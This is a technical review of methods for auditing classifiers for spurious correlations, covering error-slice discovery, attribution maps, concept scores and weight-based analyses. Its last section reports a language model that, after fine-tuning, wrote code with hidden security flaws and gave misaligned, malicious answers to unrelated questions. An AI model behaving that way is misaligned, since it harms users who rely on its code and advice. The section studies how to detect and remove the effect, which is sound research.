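A class can contain more than one weak subgroup. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognised 54.6% of images of aquatic mammals but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. An earlier method, which drew a single boundary between the images a model got right and those it got wrong, would put beavers and whales in the same group.

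The 2024 method, called DIM, looks for one pattern at a time. For each image it takes the CLIP vector x and a list z of facts about the model's behaviour, such as its scores and whether its answer was right. It then finds the directions w and h that maximise the average of

(w · x) × (h · z)

DIM first finds a visual pattern that varies with a pattern in the model's behaviour. It then subtracts what that pattern explains and searches the remainder for another. Each held-out image is assigned to the pattern on which it scores highest, and the groups with the lowest accuracy become candidate failure groups. To name these groups, DIM retrieves similar captioned pictures from a large web collection and has a language model summarise the captions. The auditor must choose the number of rounds without knowing how many subgroups exist. Low accuracy on a group, such as pictures of whales, also doesn't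 show that the model relies on a misleading cue, because whales may simply be hard to recognise.

### What has improved since

Newer methods do more of the search in text. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studied models that detect a collapsed lung. It subtracted the average vector of the images a model got wrong from the average of those it got right, then retrieved the sentences from radiology reports that best matched the difference. A language model read these sentences and suggested that the image model might be relying on chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on them does worst on patients who have not yet been treated.

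*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) begins with the descriptions. One model uses general knowledge and captions of the images to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Another model scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

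The team compared precision at 10 on the three versions of NICO++, in which the correlation holds for 75%, 90% or 95% of images. The table includes a version of FACTS from *ViG-Bias* (2024) that also uses visual explanations of the model's predictions.

| Method | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| FACTS with visual explanations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
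| LADDER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

GH-ESD improves on FACTS by 0.06 to 0.08, much less than FACTS improved on Domino. LADDER does worse than FACTS here, although it did better in its own tests, especially on medical images.

GH-ESD has a clearer advantage in finding errors about single objects in crowded scenes. It scored 0.73 on a new benchmark, against 0.63 for a method that combines tags and 0.28 for an adapted FACTS. It also gave a person only 102 groups to read, compared with 3,666 from the tagging method. But the team had replaced every error outside the groups defined by its experts with the correct answer, which removed the stray errors that would complicate a real search. GH-ESD's statistical check also has a weakness, because it calculates the trend in many small windows of the data and keeps the steepest, so it too selects the most extreme of many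 results. A version that used significance tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction worked about equally well and seems safer.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) uses models that first predict concepts a person can understand and then base their answer on those concepts. It clusters the errors by which concepts the model got wrong. Researchers usually blame the background for errors on Waterbirds, a standard test dataset that pastes land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be "medium size", a label that belongs to water birds 94% of the time. The model got about 80% of land birds on water right, so the background alone could not explain its errors.

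CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.0 across four datasets and beat or matched every method it was compared with, but the comparison left out FACTS and GH-ESD. In that comparison, Domino scored only 0.53 on Waterbirds with an ordinary network, although it had scored 1.0 in the FACTS experiments. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, so the correlation held there too. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels, and a company whose model doesn't work through concepts would have to train or adapt one that does. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also reports a gain over Domino, in a benchmark with 886 settings. The tests differ too much to identify one best method.

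### OODSelect: when better models do worse

Developers choosing among several models usually pick the one with the highest held-out accuracy. Many studies support this choice, finding that models that do better on data from the training source usually also do better on data from elsewhere. Some researchers concluded that harmful correlations are rare in practice. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues found exceptions to the accuracy pattern in several real datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks lack the changes between training and test data that would expose such correlations.

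In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched new data for groups of cases on which models that did better on held-out cases did worse. Suppose model A is better than model B on held-out cases, and also diagnoses 850 of 1,000 patients correctly at a new hospital, while B diagnoses 800 correctly. On a group of 300 of these patients, A could still be right only 180 times and B 225 times. The average hides this because A does so much better on the other 700.

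The team's method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original sources, varying their design, starting weights and settings, and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Run every model on every case from the new source and record which answers are right.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each new case a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the weighted accuracy on the new cases correlates as negatively as possible with held-out accuracy, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to S.
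4. Check the chosen subset on models that took no part in choosing it.

The objective in the third step is

minimise corr(held-out accuracy, accuracy on subset) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

The researchers transformed the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, then computed the correlation across models. A value of −1 would mean that the models' transformed accuracies on the subset fall in a straight line as their transformed held-out accuracies rise. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S and treated a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few unusual models can't distort it.

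| New data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
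| Wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models classified images as normal or abnormal. They were trained on four collections, and the new images came from a fifth. The reversal is almost perfect in a subset of 30,000 X-rays, where both correlations are −0.99. It is also strong for the comment models, which detected toxic language. The tissue models detected tumours, and their result on the fifth hospital's slides is weaker than it looks. The rank correlation is positive, so a few models probably made the other correlation negative. Both correlations are clearly negative in a smaller subset of 15,000 of those slides.

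Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. In small subsets of the cases that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, so the method does more than collect hard cases. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the researchers chose the subset with one family of model designs and tested it on another.

Wrong labels may still explain part of the reversal. If someone has labelled a healthy X-ray as diseased, a good model that calls it healthy is counted as wrong, and a poor model is more likely to match that label. The comparison with the hardest cases doesn't fully rule this out, because good and poor models can't differ much on cases that nearly every model gets wrong.

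The size of a subset is also a poor measure of how many people a better model would harm. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.46 is only a tendency. A subset can also include cases that every model gets right, which make it larger without changing the models' order. If better models did worse on 10,000 X-rays and every model got another 30,000 right, the reversal would still appear across all 40,000.

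OODSelect also does not name the cue. In the X-ray subset, a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs was somewhat more common than in the full data (68% against 61%). The researchers had other models describe the subsets of photographs, but the descriptions were unreliable, and one description of the everyday photographs mentioned X-rays. The method also has no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested their subsets on new models but not on new cases. Because it can require thousands of trained models, it is better suited to researchers who build benchmarks than to an auditor with one model. Such an auditor can still use the subsets the team has published, or compare a few candidate models on each cluster before accepting the one with the best average.

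### Errors that never appear, and harms that are not errors

All these methods need cases in which the cue causes the model to make errors. If every diseased X-ray had a hospital tag and no healthy one did, a model that used only the tag would make no errors, and the auditor would have nothing to cluster. In that case, the auditor can collect data from other hospitals or use a method that doesn't require errors, such as searching the model's weights.

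A group may also have no meaning. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some groups contain only noise, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the groups from Domino and FACTS often mixed unrelated attributes. People and language models can still invent a plausible description for such a group. The description can also be wrong when the group has a clear meaning. In one test on photographs of faces, Domino's top keywords for a group of misclassified women included "man". Auditors should therefore test the description with counterfactual pairs, for example by digitally removing the chest tube from an X-ray and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

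Unfair decisions can escape the search even when the data and descriptions are good, because the search counts only wrong answers. The lender's model that relies on an applicant's tone, for example, would mostly be right. If the labels are past decisions by biased loan officers, the model will score better by copying the bias. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly point out that the association between gender and occupation can persist in both training and test data and so appear harmless. An auditor who suspects this kind of harm can cluster the applications in the same way but compare refusal rates instead of error rates.

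## Using explanations of single predictions to find an unknown cue

A search for error slices misses a cue that never leads to an error. An auditor can also compute an explanation of a single prediction, right or wrong, and check it for features that shouldn't matter. For example, the explanation of a correct diagnosis might point to the hospital tag.

### Maps, concept scores and influence rankings

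An attribution map gives each pixel or word of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest maps use the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

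R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output, and the auditor can draw them over the image as a heatmap.

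A concept score measures how much a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept the auditor has named. The usual method, TCAV, needs some images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and some that don't. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets by the model's internal activity, and the classifier gives a direction in that activity that represents the tag. The score is the share of images in the class for which moving the activity slightly in that direction would increase the model's output for the class.

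An influence ranking orders the training examples by their effect on one prediction. It estimates, without retraining the model, how the model's error on a test case would change if a training example counted slightly more. If the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray all have tags as well, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag.

### The horse classifier and Clever Hans

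Attribution maps owe much of their reputation to an experiment by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns in different parts of an image. The experiment used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

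The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags, and researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing them.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. These counterfactual pairs showed that the model relied on the tag, which the map had identified as a candidate cue.

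Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, could not answer without seeing his questioners' faces, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue.

Reading thousands of maps one at a time is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. It computes a map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. It then looks for groups whose maps have many links to each other and few to maps outside the group. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue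 suggests four groups. A person then looks at each group and decides what its maps have in common.

The older model's maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

The method also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by hand. They had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels to fill the extra space. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

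### Testing explanations on planted cues

The horse and aeroplane examples show that maps can reveal an unsuspected cue, but not how often they do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with planted correlations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (ICLR 2022). They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. For each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

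The researchers confirmed that a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. The score was the fraction of these images that moved to the class that had the cue in training. For example, if 180 of 200 hand X-rays move to "pre-puberty" after a tag is added, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class.

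They then compared the maps in three ways:

| Measure | Maps it compares | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Faulty model on images with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | The map reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models on images without the cue | Nothing in the map would alert an auditor |
| False alarm | Sound and faulty models on images with the cue | A sound model can look faulty |

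Each measure uses an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The researchers tested four kinds of map. The first is the plain gradient. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. The third, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The fourth, guided backpropagation, passes only positive signals back through the network. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

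| Method | Known-cue detection, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known-cue detection, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The maps located the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but even someone who knew about the blur could not identify it from them. Guided backpropagation located the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms. Earlier research had found that methods of this type respond little to what a network's later layers have learned, which may be why guided backpropagation produces similar maps for different models.

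The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Three of the methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two models, but two sound models may also produce different maps, and the measure has no baseline for that. An auditor also wouldn't normally have a sound version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all kinds of explanation, and argues that some may be effective for unknown cues.

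Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for each by name. The scores produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty model's scores did not differ significantly from the sound model's. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or blur.

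Influence rankings were useful if the auditor chose a test image with the cue, a tag, because more of the top-ranked training images then had it too. An auditor who didn't know about the tag could be falsely reassured by the rankings. One common check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and faulty models scored better on it than sound ones. Only one class had tags in training, so matching images by tag also matched them by class.

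### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible unintended cues, but not the other. Participants saw a SmoothGrad map, concept scores, an influence ranking, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

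| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the faulty model conclusively. Each lowered their median rating of it from 4 to 3, a change the paper marks as statistically significant, but a rating of 3 indicates only doubt. The influence ranking also lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Among the warned participants, only concept scores brought the faulty model's median rating below the midpoint.

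People may also overestimate what they have learned from an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites research in which users felt they understood a model better than they could demonstrate. In several of the studies it reviews, explanations made people rely more on an AI's decisions, right or wrong, though in others explanations reduced overreliance.

### Why an image without the cue rarely reveals it

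An attribution map divides the output among the pixels of one image, so it can't highlight a tag if the image has none. An influence ranking for that image will tend to return training images that resemble it in other ways, and a concept score covers only the concept that the auditor chose. The auditor also has to explain the right output. If tags are correlated with "pre-puberty", an explanation of the score for another age group may not show them.

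Rare cues are easy to miss. If 2% of images have a tag and an auditor reads 20 randomly chosen explanation maps, the chance that none of them comes from a tagged image is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 200 maps the chance falls to about 2%, but the auditor still has to notice the few tagged images and recognise that they matter.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reproduced the problem by planting a patch in a sheep-recognition task. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, could not show the patch in a misclassified test image that didn't contain it. The paper proposes finding the training images that most influenced the prediction, then mapping which parts of those images mattered. This could reveal a cue missing from the test image, if the auditor has the training data.

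Cues that always appear in the same place are a partial exception. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images with a planted marker. On images without the marker, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the marker's usual position 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. A map that highlights an empty corner would be a good reason for suspicion. But an auditor can't count on this, because a larger experiment with five other methods found almost no such trace.

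### Why maps raise false alarms

The experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, is the most direct challenge so far to the story of the horse classifier. They trained models to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had one, so the watermark was uncorrelated with the animal. The third had no watermarks.

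The models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same correlation but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

To measure how strongly a map highlighted the watermark, the researchers divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for the same images without it, whichever version of the training data the model had learned from. Depending on the method, whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. When the researchers compared the first two versions, whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained only 2% to 3%.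 Even models trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them.

Part of the reason is that maps tend to highlight whatever is bright or has sharp edges. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradients by its difference from a baseline image, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, integrated gradients gave the watermark less importance in the models trained with watermarks, although the pictures looked the same.

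A sound model may also use the watermark legitimately. If the watermark covers part of a dog's face, the model has to account for it to recognise what is underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It carries no information about the answer, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that does.

Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness in models that relied much more heavily on their cue. They measured how similar the models' maps of tagged images were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the similarity with the gradient method was 0.76 for the sound models and 0.71 for the faulty ones. An auditor who saw only the maps would have had no reason to trust the sound models more.

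Clark and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same settings as in the horse experiment, and they suggest re-examining earlier successes. The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds because it is based on the edited photographs. The two models' maps also differed on the same tagged image, which suggests that the maps reflected more than brightness. But the models were of different types, and the researchers had used different propagation rules for them, so either of these could also explain the difference.

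Explanations did better in an experiment with sound recordings. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise emotions from recordings with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. In the paper's example, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, but gave more to the word "great".

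An auditor can reduce false alarms by producing the same maps for a model known not to use the tag, or by running an edge filter on the image. If the result highlights the tag as strongly as the original map does, the original map is not evidence that the audited model relies on the tag. Editing the tag out and running the model again is usually simpler.

### Grouping many maps

The aeroplane padding suggests that a collection of maps can reveal a cue that people miss in individual maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) supports this with a method that divides images into segments and summarises how much importance the maps assign to each. The method detected planted cues even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

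Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had more trouble with SpRAy. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and the cue matched the label so closely that some groups in which the two disagreed contained just ten images. SpRAy worked poorly with this imbalance and with complicated cues. For example, when a model for recognising blond hair uses gender as a cue, the evidence may be spread over the chin, eyebrows and makeup, so the maps don't form clear clusters.

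Delzer and Bender tried maps from different layers of the network, several clustering algorithms and sorting by hand. For some datasets they found acceptable groups only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) presents a newer method for grouping maps, but it starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows.

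Grouping also doesn't prevent false alarms. If maps highlight any bright tag, the tagged images may form a group whether or not the model uses the tag. An unexpected group therefore points only to a possible cue, which an auditor should test with counterfactual pairs. SpRAy can still suggest a cue that the auditor hadn't suspected, which single explanations seldom do.

### Explanations of language models

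Most of this evidence comes from images, but Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested explanations of language models that detect hate speech. They used BERT, RoBERTa and three small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, and compared 16 ways of scoring the importance of each word. They listed words that refer to race, gender or religion, such as "Muslim", and took the highest score that a method gave to any of these words in a comment.

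They compared this with a direct measure of reliance, which they obtained by replacing the words for one group with words for other groups. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 60% when it is about Christians and 64% when it is about Jews. The comment's unfairness score is the difference between 80% and the average of the other two, 62%, which is 18 percentage points.

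The best explanation methods generally gave the listed words more importance in the comments with higher unfairness scores. For BERT, the best method was to remove each word in turn and measure how the output changed. For one of the Qwen models, the size of the gradient worked better. These methods were more reliable than the models' own written reasons. However, none of the explanations was reliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

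As with images, the explanations worked for cues the researchers had already listed. An auditor with such a list could swap the words directly, as Wang and colleagues did to check the explanations, so the maps would mainly help decide which comments to test first. The study doesn't show whether someone without the list would have noticed the bias.

It also left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues found that the importance scores for such models fell mainly on the reasoning rather than the original comment. A map of importance scores for the comment alone would therefore miss much of what led to the answer.

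## Searching the model's weights and internal features

Searching for error slices requires cases that the model gets wrong, and an attribution map requires an input that contains the cue. An auditor may have neither. But if a model learned to use a hospital tag, its weights encode the link between the tag and the prediction, whatever images the auditor has. Those weights are millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so the auditor needs a way to connect them with things a person can name.

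### Comparing a class's weights with words

CLIP makes this easier, because its vectors for pictures and phrases can be compared directly. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, use this to put words to what a classifier has learned. Their method, first called WASP and later BEE, has four steps:

1. Add a final layer to CLIP with one list of weights per class, and start each list at the vector for the class's name. The weights for "fire truck" begin as CLIP's vector for those two words.
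2. Train this layer on the labelled images. The weights move towards whatever separates fire trucks from other classes, which may include firefighters.
3. Collect phrases from automatic captions of the training images, and use a language model and a dictionary to delete any phrase related to a class.
4. Score each remaining phrase against each class, and keep the phrases at the top of the ranking, before the scores level off.

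The score of phrase c for class k is

score = w_k · c − (lowest value of w · c for any class)

where w_k is the class's list of weights. The classifier rates an image by the same kind of product, so a phrase with a high value describes something that would raise the class's rating if it appeared in a picture. The subtraction removes phrases that resemble every class. Suppose "firemen" gets 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and its lowest value with any class is −0.05. Its score for fire trucks is 0.35. If "outdoor scene" gets 0.20 with fire trucks and at least 0.18 with everything else, its score is at most 0.02.

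The researchers tested three of the candidates on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the animal with the suspected cue, and checked the pictures by hand.

| Animal | Added cue | Correct, alone | Correct, with cue | Given the label of an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
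| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The drop in accuracy probably overstates the model's reliance on the cue, because the pictures are not strict counterfactual pairs. Every picture is new, and an added person or plate can make the animal smaller or partly cover it. In the newspaper pictures, 62.5% of the answers were neither the dog nor a crossword. The peafowl result is much clearer, because the model labelled nearly all the pictures "fire truck" and never did so without the firefighters.

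Ten other models trained on ImageNet recognised every peafowl shown alone, but only between 4.6% and 81.5% of those shown among firefighters. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes mainly from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with their trucks, and not from CLIP. That is plausible, but the comparison gives only these models' share of correct answers, so clutter may have caused some of the errors.

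BEE's main claimed advantage is that it works even when no training example contradicts the cue. To test this, the researchers removed every training image in Waterbirds that showed a bird on the "wrong" background. A classifier trained on the rest got 43.2% right in its worst group of test images. They then retrained it, penalizing any class whose weights resembled one of BEE's phrases more than the other classes' weights did. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% with random unrelated phrases and 50.4% with phrases from a method that searches the data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3%, but on the CelebA photographs it hardly changed.

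BEE also works on text. In a collection of notes on chest examinations, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Notes on healthy patients often mention the examination, while other notes describe the disease directly. When the researchers added the phrase to every note, which doesn't change the correct answer, the classifier caught about 2% fewer of the notes that reported a disease, a small drop that still means more missed illnesses.

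The search takes little compute. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours on ordinary graphics cards, and each additional embedding model took about two minutes. But the phrases come from captions, so the auditor needs the training images and a captioning model whose captions mention the cue. The captions might mention a firefighter or perhaps a hospital tag, but they are unlikely to describe the noise of a photoacoustic scanner.

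### Tracing concepts through a vision model

BEE examines only a model's last layer. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng follow concepts through the earlier layers of vision transformers, the design behind many current image models. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features have to reproduce what later layers compute from the model's activity, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features reproduce the activity itself. The transcoder's weights therefore describe how one feature affects another, and they stay the same for every image.

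The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

link = (share of images in which both are active) × (d_s · e_t)

Here d_s is what feature s adds to the layers in between, and e_t is the pattern that activates t. The first factor is needed because many pairs have a large product but almost never occur together.

To check that these links matter, the researchers took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced each class's ten most strongly linked features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing ten random features didn't reduce it. When they chose the features by the product alone, accuracy fell only to 48%. The effect was smaller in DINO, a model trained without labels, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

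Chen and colleagues first identify the feature that contributes most to a class's score. They then count how often each earlier feature is active together with that top feature in pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. An earlier feature that is strongly linked to the top feature but rarely occurs with the class is a candidate for an unintended correlation. In a model trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had reported. Two classes are too few to estimate how often the rule gives false positives.

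The rule also depends on the images being free of the bias. In the invented X-ray example, 95% of the diseased images have a hospital tag, so an auditor who used those images for the count would find that the tag has a strong link and occurs often. Chen and colleagues call features with both properties "causal". Combining three collections of images helps if the bias appears in only one of them. A cue that appears in none of the auditor's images gets a link of zero, whatever the weights contain, so this method depends on examples more than it first seems to.

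The same features can help remove a cue. On Waterbirds, the researchers suppressed the features that mattered only for images with one kind of background. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Suppressing the same number of random active features lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%. But the researchers had sorted the training images by background beforehand, so this tested the removal of a known cue.

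### The largest direction in a fine-tuning update

Many companies take a language model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. An auditor who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones. For each layer the result is a table of numbers, ΔW, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into simple parts:

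ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix into parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. For each part, if the layer's input contains the pattern v, the layer adds the pattern u to its output with strength σ. The patterns v and u are called singular vectors.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the strongest part of what a model learns during fine-tuning is often unwanted. Their main example is a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The flaws in its training examples varied, but all the examples were written in the manner of someone hiding bad intentions, because the instructions for generating them specified this. In an earlier experiment, training on the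 same code with an educational framing did not have this effect.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The unwanted factor is coherent. Each training example pushes the weights in the same direction for it, and only the strength of the push varies.
2. The task is complex. There are many kinds of security flaw, so the pushes that teach the task spread over many directions.
3. The link between the factor and the task is surprising. The original model did not write code in a malicious manner, so training has to change the weights a lot to create that link.

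Under these assumptions, the researchers prove a lower limit on how well the strongest part matches the unwanted factor:

match ≥ 1 − 2T / (S√r) − sampling error

A match of 1 is perfect. Before sampling error, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows, the match is at least 1 − 2T/(S√r). S and T are the sizes of the average push from the unwanted factor and from the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task's push spreads. If S is five times T and r is 25, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 5) = 0.92. If S equals T and r is 4, the lower limit is 1 − 2/2 = 0, which guarantees nothing.

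When the assumptions fail, the calculation still returns a strongest part, but that part may not be the unintended correlation. If a company fine-tunes a model to do one simple thing, such as answer in French, the strongest part is likely to be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see the lack of a guarantee as an advantage when the third assumption fails, because the method should not single out a factor that isn't dominant. However, an auditor could then miss a correlation that affects the model's decisions. A model that already associated nursing with women would need little further change to use that association when ranking applicants, so the association might not stand out in the update.

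The researchers suggest checking whether the strongest part is much stronger than the next one. In two of their experiments, it was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong, and the strength of later parts declined gradually. If the same gap doesn't recur across many layers, they advise against applying the theorem. But a gap doesn't prove that the factor is unwanted, since a simple task would produce one too.

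To test the method, they fine-tuned each model again from the start and removed from every training step the component along the strongest part.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | Strongest part blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
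| Mostly right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

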